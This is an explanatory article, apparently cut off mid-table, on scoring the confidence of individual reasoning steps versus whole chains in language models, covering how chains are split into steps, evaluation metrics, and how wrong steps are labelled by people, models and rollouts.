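# Step-level and whole-chain uncertainty in language model reasoning

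## What is being compared: one score for the chain or one for each step

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On problems that take several inferences, it usually writes out its working, called the chain of thought or chain, before it answers. A chain can contain a mistake and still read smoothly, so researchers attach confidence scores to model output, which should be high when the text is right and low when it is wrong. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence over Time* that existing methods typically reduce a whole reasoning process to a single number. Step-level methods instead score each part of the chain separately and flag the parts that look doubtful.

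A small arithmetic problem shows the difference. A school buys 6 boxes of 15 pens, gives 5 pens to each of its 7 teachers, and shares the rest equally among 5 classrooms. How many pens does each classroom get? The right answer is 11. Suppose a model writes the chain below and a step-level scorer rates each line (the scores are invented).

| Step | Text | Step-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 15 = 90, so the school has 90 pens. | 0.98 |
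| 2 | 7 × 5 = 35, so the teachers take 35 pens. | 0.97 |
| 3 | 90 − 35 = 65, so 65 pens are left. | 0.12 |
| 4 | 65 ÷ 5 = 13. | 0.91 |
| 5 | Each classroom gets 13 pens. | 0.93 |

A whole-chain scorer takes all five lines and returns one number, say 0.20, which tells the user that the solution is probably wrong but not where the error is. The step-level scorer returns five numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags only step 3, so the user can go straight to the subtraction. Here each line counts as a step, but a different rule for dividing the chain would produce different steps and scores.

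Write x for the question and s₁, …, sₙ for the steps. The whole-chain score is a function of everything:

C = F(x, s₁, …, sₙ)

The step-level score for step i is a function of that step, given the question and the steps before it:

cᵢ = f(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) gives a slightly more general form of these two formulas, which also covers conversations where a new query arrives at every step. It defines the score as the probability that a response is incorrect, so one minus the score gives a confidence.

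F scores the whole chain, including the ending, so its score can reflect the fact that 5 classrooms with 13 pens each, plus 35 pens for the teachers, makes 100 pens when the school bought only 90. The step-level function scores step 3 without the steps that follow, but its score is available as soon as the model has written that step, before later steps build on the mistake. Turning the five step scores into one score for the chain requires choosing a combining rule. The simplest rule takes the minimum, which here is 0.12.

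### Three questions about a chain

Someone who asks "Is this solution wrong?" may want to know whether the final answer is wrong, whether the chain contains an error anywhere, or which step contains the error (localisation). Variations on the pens problem show how these questions differ.

| What the chain does | Final answer | Answer wrong? | Error in the chain? | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
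| Every step is right | 11 | no | no | none |
| 90 − 35 = 65, then 65 ÷ 5 = 13 | 13 | yes | yes | step 3 |
| 90 − 35 = 65, then 65 ÷ 5 = 11 | 11 | no | yes | step 3 |
| 90 − 35 = 65, then "65 + 35 is 100, not 90, so 55 are left", then 55 ÷ 5 = 11 | 11 | no | yes | step 3 |

The chain with 65 ÷ 5 = 11 reaches a right answer by flawed reasoning, because two slips cancel out and neither is corrected. In the self-correcting chain, the model detects the discrepancy and goes back to 55. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme for tracing which earlier steps each step relies on, calls an error "unused" if no later conclusion rests on it, "neglected" if it is a premise of an answer that is still correct, and "faithful" if it leads to a wrong answer.

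A chain can reach the right answer from an unsupported assumption, even without two errors that cancel out. In an example from Mavi and colleagues, a model solving a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, assumes that two children, Mico and Marco, are now 5 and 15. The problem doesn't state these ages, but it asks only for a sum, and the invented ages lead to the right one.

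A scorer can do well on one question and badly on another. Suppose a whole-chain scorer gives 0.95 to the chain with the cancelling slips. That score is a success when graded against the final answer but a failure when graded against the reasoning. A step-level scorer that flags step 3 of the same chain has correctly detected and located an error, but a user who discards every answer whose chain carries a flag will lose a correct 11. The same can happen with the self-correcting chain. A scorer can also detect an error but miss its location. If it gives its lowest score to the division in the original chain, it has detected a problem, but a repair that starts from the division keeps the faulty 65.

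Researchers' labels reflect these distinctions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports a final-answer error rate and a trace error rate, where a trace is one sampled chain. The trace error rate is, among problems with a correct final answer, the share whose chain has at least one incorrect step. It excludes wrong answers because they are easy to filter out when a reference answer exists, whereas errors behind correct answers go undetected. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the conclusion one correctness label and each intermediate claim its own.

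*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a localisation task whose only output is the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Steps are counted from 0, so the answer for the original pens chain, where the third step is wrong, is 2. Restricting the task to the earliest error avoids having to judge later steps that build on it. Step 4, for example, divides 65 by 5 correctly, but 65 is the wrong number to divide, so it is debatable whether the step is correct.

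When the answer is right, how much the chain matters depends on what it is used for. Someone who only needs the number of pens may not care about the steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points to debugging, education and agents that operate software tools, where an incorrect intermediate step can do damage later even if the final answer is correct. For example, a pupil who copies the chain whose two errors cancel out learns two incorrect sums.

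### Uncertainty and correctness

A language model already produces probabilities, and it is tempting to read confidence straight off them. At each position the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. The usual measure of its uncertainty at that position is the entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sums token-level uncertainties of this kind over a response to get one number for the whole text.

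These probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, which is different from how likely a step is to be correct. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to the definitions, because entropy depends only on the model's own distribution while correctness depends on a set of valid answers outside the model, and there is no prior reason for the two to agree.

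The faulty subtraction can illustrate a confident error. Suppose each number is one token and, after "90 − 35 =", the model gives 65 a probability of 0.98 and 55 a probability of 0.02. The entropy is very low, about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), even though the step is wrong.

For a hesitant but valid step, suppose the model has correctly found that 55 pens are left and is about to write the division. It may begin with the number, or it may first write "So", "Now", "Then" or "Wait". Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the entropy at such a position into three parts: whether to write a connective at all, which connective to write, and what the substance will be. If s is the probability of a connective, then

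H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

where H_b(s) is the entropy of the yes-or-no choice, H_S the entropy among connectives and H_C the entropy of the content. Let the choice to use a connective be a coin flip, let the four connectives be equally likely, and let the content be 98 per cent settled on the right continuation. The total comes to about 1.4 nats, of which the content contributes only 0.05. By raw entropy this sound step looks more than fourteen times as doubtful as the false subtraction. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls such high-entropy positions "forking tokens", and its examples include "wait", "however" and "thus".

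A model can also become more certain while moving away from the right answer. If the pens chain were stopped after step 2 and the model were asked for its answer, it might give 11 a probability of 0.50, 13 a probability of 0.30 and 12 a probability of 0.20. After the faulty step 3, these probabilities become 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. The entropy over answers has dropped from 1.03 to 0.23 nats, but the right answer now has almost no probability. Conversely, a model can be uncertain without being wrong. Given the request "Name a city in the UK?", an example from Zhang and colleagues, it may spread its probability over dozens of cities, nearly all of them acceptable.

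*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "confidence" only for a step's reliability, not for the probability with which the model generated the step. Entropy may still help detect errors, but this has to be shown by experiment.

### How studies measure a scorer

Take ten answers, ranked by the confidence that some scorer gives them.

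| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes drawing the curve by moving a threshold through the confidence values and plotting, at each setting, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and if the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0,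 while a value below 0.5 means that the scorer tends to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. The items scored can be chains or single steps, and an AUROC over steps is not comparable with an AUROC over chains.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a working system has to pick one. The false-positive rate at fixed recall describes the cost of that choice. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the scorer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Flagging everything at 0.50 or below catches three of the four wrong answers and one of the six right ones, a false-positive rate of 0.17 at a recall of 0.75. Mavi and colleagues ask for a recall of at least 0.9. In this list that means catching all four wrong answers, so the threshold moves up to 0.80, three right answers go down with them, and the false-positive rate jumps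 to 0.50. (In work on trained verifiers, "false positive" can also mean a solution that reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use it that way.)

False alarms are a bigger problem when scoring steps than when scoring answers, because most steps are right. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 steps are wrong, and a scorer has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. It flags 45 wrong steps and 95 right ones, so its precision, the fraction of flagged steps that are wrong, is only about a third. Some studies also report AUCPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which reflects low precision better than AUROC does.

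Calibration is separate from ranking. If confidence scores are well calibrated, about 70 per cent of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose the ten answers are split by confidence into the top four, the middle three and the bottom three. The groups' average confidences are 0.875, 0.60 and 0.30 and their accuracies are 0.75, 0.67 and 0.33, which gives an ECE of 0.08. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but, with the same groups, raise the ECE to 0.29.

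Another measure is accuracy after rejecting the least confident answers. The ten answers have an accuracy of 0.60. The two least confident are both wrong, so rejecting them leaves six right out of eight, or 0.75. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this ACC@80% because 80 per cent of the answers remain. Rejecting a third answer, which is right, lowers accuracy to 0.71. Some papers plot accuracy at every rejection rate and report the area under the curve.

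None of these measures tests whether a scorer can locate the first error in a chain. Zheng and colleagues test this with two accuracies. The first is the share of chains with an error in which the scorer names the first wrong step, and the second is the share of clean chains that it passes. They call the harmonic mean of the two F1. A scorer that locates 60 per cent of first errors and passes 90 per cent of clean chains gets 0.72, while one that never flags a step gets zero because it locates no errors.

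Final accuracy, the share of questions that the complete system answers correctly, also depends on how well the model uses the scorer's flags. Even a flawless scorer would not raise it if the model could not use them. If flags prompt a model to retry, and it fixes two of the four wrong answers above but spoils one right answer, final accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

Final accuracy is also the usual measure when a system samples many chains for one question and must choose one answer. Majority voting takes the most common final answer and needs no scorer. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained verifier that gives a complete solution one score, so it has the form of F. A process reward model (PRM) is a trained verifier that scores each step given the steps before it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the PRM in the same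 form as f.

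## Where one step ends and the next begins

A reasoning chain must be divided into steps before a step-level scorer can rate it. The divisions determine how many scores there are, what each one covers and which parts of the chain can be flagged. A whole-chain scorer does not need them. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules used to divide chains and finds no consensus on what counts as a step.

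### Rules that search the text or the token sequence

The most common rule starts a new step at each blank line, meaning wherever the raw text has two newline characters in a row. Models usually leave a blank line between thoughts anyway, so the rule needs no special prompt. It also works while the model is still writing. Lightman and colleagues also separated steps by line breaks when they collected human labels.

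Splitting at blank lines fails when the layout does not follow the reasoning. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, that puts "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" in one paragraph and the equation in the next. This splitting counts them as two steps, although the lead-in makes no claim that could be wrong. Layout also differs between models. On GSM8K, Belkhiter and colleagues count an average of 14 blank-line steps per chain for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 24 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 40 for QwQ-32B, all open models trained to write long chains. The 14B model averages 95 steps of about 34 tokens on competition problems from MATH500 and 469 steps of about 28 tokens on the harder AIME problems.

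Another option is to prompt the model to write "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, then use a pattern search to cut the text before each marker. The resulting steps are the ones the model labeled, but the search finds nothing if the model leaves the markers out. When that happens, Zhao's 2026 study of entropy along a chain splits the text at blank lines or sentences instead, so two chains in the same dataset may have steps of different kinds. Other researchers prompt the model to write a special separator between thoughts. Belkhiter and colleagues consider this inefficient, because it adds tokens, and unreliable, because models did not learn to do it in pretraining.

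Splitting by sentence ends a step at each full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This produces small units regardless of layout, but the program must distinguish full stops from decimal points, and equations often have no closing punctuation. A mathematical inference can also span several sentences. If one sentence states a condition and the next applies it wrongly, the error lies in the relation between the two steps.

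Cue-word cutting starts a new step at expressions such as "wait" or "therefore". Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, describe a complete version, which they use to find redundant reasoning. It has three lists of phrases:

- Confusion phrases, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", introduce a check or a change of approach.
- Progression phrases, such as "First" and "Next", continue the current line of reasoning.
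- Summary phrases, such as "So" and "Therefore", draw a conclusion from what came before.

A confusion phrase starts a new step anywhere in the text, while progression and summary phrases do so only after a blank line. The program then merges fragments below a minimum length with a neighbour. Short confusion fragments join the text after them, and short summary fragments join the text before them. Short progression fragments also join the text after them, unless that text opens with a confusion phrase. The progression list includes "I", "We" and "To", which can begin almost any sentence, so progression boundaries still depend largely on blank lines. If a model changes direction without using a listed phrase, the program doesn't start a new step.

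Splitting a chain into fixed-length token windows requires only the token sequence and a window length. For every step except perhaps the last, the average is taken over the same number of tokens. However, the boundaries don't depend on content, so they can fall in the middle of an equation.

High-entropy cutting starts a new step where the entropy of the model's token probabilities passes a threshold, on the assumption that the reasoning could go in different directions there. This requires access to the model's internals, and Belkhiter and colleagues report that it often splits a step between equations. It also puts no boundary at a confident error, such as the false subtraction with an entropy of 0.10 nats. Because every step after the first begins with a high-entropy token, a scorer that also uses entropy gives those steps lower confidence, and short steps are affected most.

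### Rules that use a model

A second language model can segment a chain by following written instructions and returning the text with tags around each step. The boundaries can then follow the meaning, but this method requires an extra model call, and the second model may alter the text while copying it.

Xiong and colleagues use a second model to produce training data, and their instructions give criteria for a self-contained step. A step should have a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing one calculation, and its logic should continue from line to line without interruption. A new step should begin when the solution enters a new phase, such as when it moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer. These criteria place a lead-in and the equation it introduces in the same step.

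Xiong and colleagues train a model to mark its own steps as it writes. They start with 20,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers keep up to four correct ones. Llama-3.1-70B then divides each remaining solution into steps eight times. The researchers discard any divided version that departs from the original text or the required format, and fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest. They use a similar procedure for the 7B model.

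| Model | Cutting rule | Steps per chain | Tokens per chain | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Blank lines | 9.6 | 687 | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | Self-segmentation | 6.0 | 714 | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Blank lines | 9.9 | 733 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Self-segmentation | 6.8 | 768 | 73.3% |

The average step grows from about 72 to 119 tokens for the smaller model and from 74 to 113 for the larger one, with no loss of accuracy. Only someone who can fine-tune the model that writes the chain can use the method. All the training examples come from correct solutions, but a scorer is most needed for chains with mistakes.

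### Boundaries supplied by the task

Some tasks have built-in step boundaries. In an agent's log, each tool call and its result can form a step. A dialogue divides into turns, as in the multi-query setting that Mavi and colleagues include in their definition. These boundaries are easy to find and suit a user who wants to know which action to undo. But they only separate actions or messages, and the reasoning before a single tool call may contain several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

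In a reasoning graph, each node holds one statement and arrows lead from premises to conclusions. If the nodes serve as steps, a scorer can compare each statement with the ones it relies on, even when they are far apart in the text. But if the reasoning is written in ordinary prose, a person or a model first has to extract the nodes, which presents the same difficulties as segmentation by a second model.

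### One chain cut three ways

A longer version of the pens chain, with invented probabilities, shows how much the rule can matter. Each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, so each fragment below has ten tokens. The model leaves a blank line after fragments B, C and D.

| Fragment | Text | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The school has 6 × 15 = 90 pens. | 0.96 |
| B | The teachers take 7 × 5 = 35 pens. | 0.94 |
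| C | Now subtract what the teachers take from the total: | 0.60 |
| D | This leaves 90 − 35 = 65 pens over. | 0.80 |
| E | Wait, do the classrooms all get equal shares? | 0.62 |
| F | So each one gets 65 ÷ 5 = 13. | 0.94 |

The error is in D. Let the score of a step be the mean probability of its tokens.

| Cutting rule | Steps and scores | Lowest-scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | A+B 0.95, C 0.60, D 0.80, E+F 0.78 | C, a harmless lead-in |
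| Sentences | A 0.96, B 0.94, C+D 0.70, E 0.62, F 0.94 | E, a harmless question |
| Windows of 20 tokens | A+B 0.95, C+D 0.70, E+F 0.78 | C+D, which contains the error |

The token probabilities are the same in all three rows, and the mean over the whole chain is 0.81 under every rule. Only the 20-token windows give the lowest score to a step with the error, and only by luck, because the uncertain wording of C lowers the score of the false subtraction. With ten-token windows, C would have the lowest score again. Thresholds also do not carry over from one rule to another. A threshold of 0.65 flags C under the blank-line rule, E under the sentence rule and nothing under the 20-token windows.

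The effect comes from averaging. If a step's score were instead the probability of its least likely token, the lowest-scoring step would always be the one containing the chain's least likely token, and the splitting rule would only change how much text surrounds that token.

### What changes with the rule in practice

Cochran (2026) measured some of these effects in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a preregistered reproduction of Zhao's study. The method samples five short continuations at each step boundary, computes the entropy of their final answers, and tests whether the way this entropy changes along the chain predicts correctness. Cochran split the chains into steps at blank lines and excluded any chain with fewer than two usable measurements. On GSM8K, this excluded none of the chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0.2 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-8B, 1.7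 per cent from Qwen2.5-7B and 14.0 per cent from Mistral-7B.

This happened because the prompt asked for each step on its own line, but the program looked for a blank line between steps. If a model followed the instruction literally, the program counted its whole chain as one step. Cochran examined 100 of Mistral's chains. The blank-line rule had excluded 14 of them, and all 14 had at least two steps when every newline counted as a boundary. The median chain in this sample had 2 steps under the blank-line rule and 8 under the newline rule. For Qwen2.5-7B on 100 MATH-500 problems, the medians were 7 and 25.

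Chains with few steps also passed the study's main test more often. A chain passes if its entropy never rises by more than a small tolerance from one measurement to the next. Mistral's GSM8K chains had a median of three measurements, and 69.3 per cent of them passed, while Qwen2.5-7B's had a median of five, and 56.3 per cent passed. Part of this difference arises because entropy has fewer opportunities to rise in a shorter series.

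Cochran also limited each chain to eight steps, since a chain with 40 would have required about 205 continuations. Any further text was added to the last step. Roughly half of Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 chains had eight or more steps, and for those that exceeded the limit, the last measurement covered a tail of unknown length. In the detailed MATH-500 sample, 65 of the 67 complete chains produced no continuation at the final boundary because they already contained the answer, so their last measurement came from one step earlier. This didn't happen in any of the 33 chains that had run out of tokens. The "final entropy" therefore described different points in finished and unfinished chains. Cochran had planned to compare cutting by newline, by sentence and by 40-token window, but did not run the comparison.

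Other settings that count steps have the same weakness. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stops a chain when its steps become repetitive, and one of its fallback rules applies only after 50 steps. Fifty steps come to 1,700 tokens at 34 tokens per step, but almost 6,000 at 119.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a result depends on the rule used to divide chains into steps. The hypothesis comes from psycholinguistics and holds that speakers spread information evenly over an utterance. Gwak and colleagues first split chains at blank lines, averaged token entropy within each step, and used these averages to choose one of five sampled chains per question. Choosing chains with few abrupt jumps between neighbouring steps generally gave higher accuracy, and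 so did choosing chains with high variance overall. They then divided the chains in two other ways, into windows of 2,048 tokens and at cue words, for three open models on three mathematics competitions.

With the windows, choosing the chain with the fewest jumps gave the same accuracy as choosing the one with the most in all nine combinations of model and competition. The definition of a jump probably explains this. A change counts as a jump only if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average change, and none of n numbers can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean. A chain therefore needs at least 11 changes, or 12 windows, to have a jump, which means more than 22,500 tokens. In shorter chains the count is always zero. Gwak and colleagues report that the expected order persists, but their criterion allows ties. The variance measure did keep its order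 in eight of the nine combinations.

Cue words had the opposite effect. The jump measure kept its order in seven combinations, but the variance measure kept its order in only four, tied in two and reversed in three. Gwak and colleagues describe the trends as stable, which is hard to accept for the variance measure. The tests are also small. AIME2025 has 30 problems, so one question changes accuracy by 0.03.

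### Steps too small to judge and too large to locate an error

Small steps let a flag locate an error more precisely, but many of them contain little to judge. Suppose each line of the original five-line pens chain were split into two steps, a lead-in and an equation. The chain would have ten steps but still one error, so the share of wrong steps would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, and a scorer could raise its accuracy by approving lead-ins. False alarms also increase with the number of steps. A scorer that wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct steps would raise about 23 false flags in an AIME chain of 469 steps.

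Xiong and colleagues directly tested somewhat larger steps. They trained 1.5B judges on chains split at blank lines and on self-segmented chains, then measured how well the judges located first errors on ProcessBench. ProcessBench supplies its own steps, so only the training data changed. Self-segmentation reduced the number of steps to label in the training data from 5.5 million to 3.5 million.

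| Training method | Labelling scheme | F1, blank lines | F1, self-segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chance of success after the step | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Change in the chance of success | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Chance of success after the step | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Change in the chance of success | 31.0 | 36.2 |

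The fine-tuned judges' scores hardly changed, while the judges trained by reinforcement learning, which write an analysis before each verdict, gained 3.7 and 5.2 points, with the largest gains on the benchmark's two olympiad-level parts. Xiong and colleagues suggest that self-segmentation removes uninformative steps and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. The result supports steps of around 120 tokens over steps of around 70 for training this kind of judge, but the researchers did not test larger steps.

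Very large steps lose the advantage that step-level scores have over a whole-chain score in locating errors. An AIME chain of 469 steps of 28 tokens each has about 13,000 tokens. Windows of 2,048 tokens would divide it into seven steps, and a user would have to search well over a thousand words to find the error behind a flag.

The size of a step can decide whether it counts as wrong. In the self-correcting pens chain, "90 − 35 = 65" is an error if it forms a step of its own. If it shares a step with the correction to 55, the step ends on the right number, and a judge could reasonably approve it. The criteria of Xiong and colleagues support a boundary between the error and the correction, because the model has moved from calculating to checking, but splitting the chain at paragraph breaks might not separate them.

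## How a step comes to be labelled wrong

Once a chain is divided into steps, the wrong ones have to be labelled, and every localisation result depends on those labels. The labels come from people, reference solutions, other models or repeated attempts to finish the chain, and different sources can give the same step different labels.

### Labels from people

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, holds about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Under their instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress. Every other step is negative, including a correct calculation that is hard to check. The labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular route.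 For most of the project, they first had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions. The researchers mainly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, so PRM800K contains few solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

ProcessBench is a test set of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The problems range from GSM8K to the olympiad-level collections OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions because the annotators hesitated without these. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed.

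Among the solutions with an error that ProcessBench kept, the first three annotators agreed on 67 per cent in GSM8K and 48 per cent in Omni-MATH. For error-free solutions, the figures were 96 and 80 per cent. Because ProcessBench removed the most debatable solutions, its scores probably overstate how well a scorer would do on unfiltered chains.

### Comparison with a reference

If a dataset lists the facts behind an answer, a program can check each step against them. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,000 Japanese questions that each require two or three facts. One question is whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. The model writes its evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, and GPT-4.1 compares them with the triplets in the dataset.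 The model dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980, but the dataset gives 1951. Tarantino won in 1994, so the answer is still right even though one triplet is wrong. In a manual check of 300 samples, people agreed with GPT-4.1's labels 93 to 100 per cent of the time.

With these labels, Ishii and colleagues tested which confidence scores best identify correct answers with wrong evidence. They sampled ten responses per question, scored each triplet by the share of responses containing it, and took the lowest triplet score. The table gives the AUROC.

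| Score used | Phi-4 | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest triplet score | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Whole-chain score | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Answer score | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The answer score and the triplet score both come from the ten samples, so comparing them is fair. The whole-chain score is instead a number the model gives when asked for its confidence. When the models give triplet scores in the same way, those scores rank correct evidence slightly better than the whole-chain score for GPT-4.1-mini and Phi-4, and no better for Llama-4-Maverick. Much of the gain over whole-chain scoring may therefore come from sampling.

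Sampling also misses some errors. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong triplets that had the maximum score, and about half contained a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871. Comparing steps with a reference is harder in mathematics, where a sound solution may share no steps with the reference.

### Judgement by a stronger model or a proof checker

A stronger model can label each step in the chain and give a reason for the label. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had people check such labels on long mathematical chains and accept them only if both the label and the reason were sound. The checkers accepted 96 per cent of the step labels from OpenAI's o1, 73 per cent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67 per cent from GPT-4o.

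Agreement also depends on what a judge has to decide. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a verifier for question answering with search, using labels from the open model QwQ-32B. Human auditors agreed with 84 per cent of the labels. In an audit by a frontier model, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 on answer steps but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful new information.

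*LeanPRM* (2026) translates steps into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and uses the result of the check as the label. The translation can introduce mistakes. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it is labelled wrong because its Lean version writes the theorem's name in a form that Lean does not accept.

Researchers can plant an error in a chain and record its position, so they know where it is without needing a judge. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) does this with 225 chains of medical reasoning. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

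### Rollouts

Rollout labelling, also called Monte Carlo estimation, needs only the right final answer. A model known as the completer receives the question and the chain up to step t, and finishes the solution k times. The step's score is the share of these rollouts that succeed:

ĉₜ = (rollouts that reach the right answer) / k

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses eight rollouts, and its standard version labels a step correct if at least one succeeds. The following example applies this rule to the pens problem, with invented counts.

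| Last step given to the completer | Rollouts that reach 11 | Rollout label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 15 = 90 | 7 of 8 | correct |
| 2. 7 × 5 = 35 | 7 of 8 | correct |
| 3. 90 − 35 = 65 | 2 of 8 | correct |
| 4. 65 ÷ 5 = 13 | 0 of 8 | wrong |

After step 3, two of the eight rollouts add 65 to 35, find that the sum is not 90, change the remainder to 55 and reach the correct answer, 11. Step 3 is therefore labelled good even though its subtraction is wrong, and the division is the first step labelled wrong.

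A wrong step can be labelled correct even if the completer seldom repairs errors. If each rollout has a 10 per cent chance of repairing the mistake, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 0.57. On hard problems, a correct step can also be labelled wrong. If the completer succeeds only 10 per cent of the time from a correct step, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.43.

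Ding and colleagues found both mistakes when they compared rollout labels from four open models with ProcessBench's human labels. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions the completer seldom solved. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved. *SCAN* therefore softens the labels of up to two steps before the first step with no successful rollout, dividing each step's rollout score by the completer's success rate on the whole question and capping the result at 1. If that rate is 7 in 8 for the pens problem, step 2 keeps a label of 1 and step 3 gets 0.25 / 0.875 = 0.29.

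Labels also depend on the choice of completer. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two models gave the same label to only 79 per cent of steps and agreed less on longer chains. In a code-testing task, people corrected 46 of 450 step labels, about 10 per cent, according to *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026).

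Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method that needs less compute, OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It would need about nine tests for a chain of 469 steps. But binary search assumes that once all the rollouts from one step fail, all the rollouts from later steps will fail too. This may be false if a later step corrects the error.

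*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compared the main label sources by training 7B verifiers on them and measuring first-error F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judgement by Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
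| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on grade-school problems and the worst on olympiad problems. One likely reason is that a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when problems are hard. In ProcessBench, 3.5 per cent of the GSM8K solutions with a right answer contain an error, compared with 51.8 per cent in Omni-MATH. Rollout labelling would count all of these as successes. The rollout and model-judge rows use the same solutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the labels, but the human labels are for different solutions. Rollouts and the model judge agreed on the location of the error in only about 40 per cent of samples.

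### After the first error

Many datasets follow a first-error convention. PRM800K's labellers mostly stopped at the first negative step, partly to make the comparison with whole-solution labels fair. For a wrong solution, both kinds of label show that an error exists, and the step labels add only its location. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a stricter version that counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect.

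The convention fails on self-correcting chains. Suppose the pens chain makes its usual mistake in step 3 and repairs it in step 5.

| Step | Labels stop at first error | Everything later is wrong | Only new errors are wrong | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. 90 − 35 = 65 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
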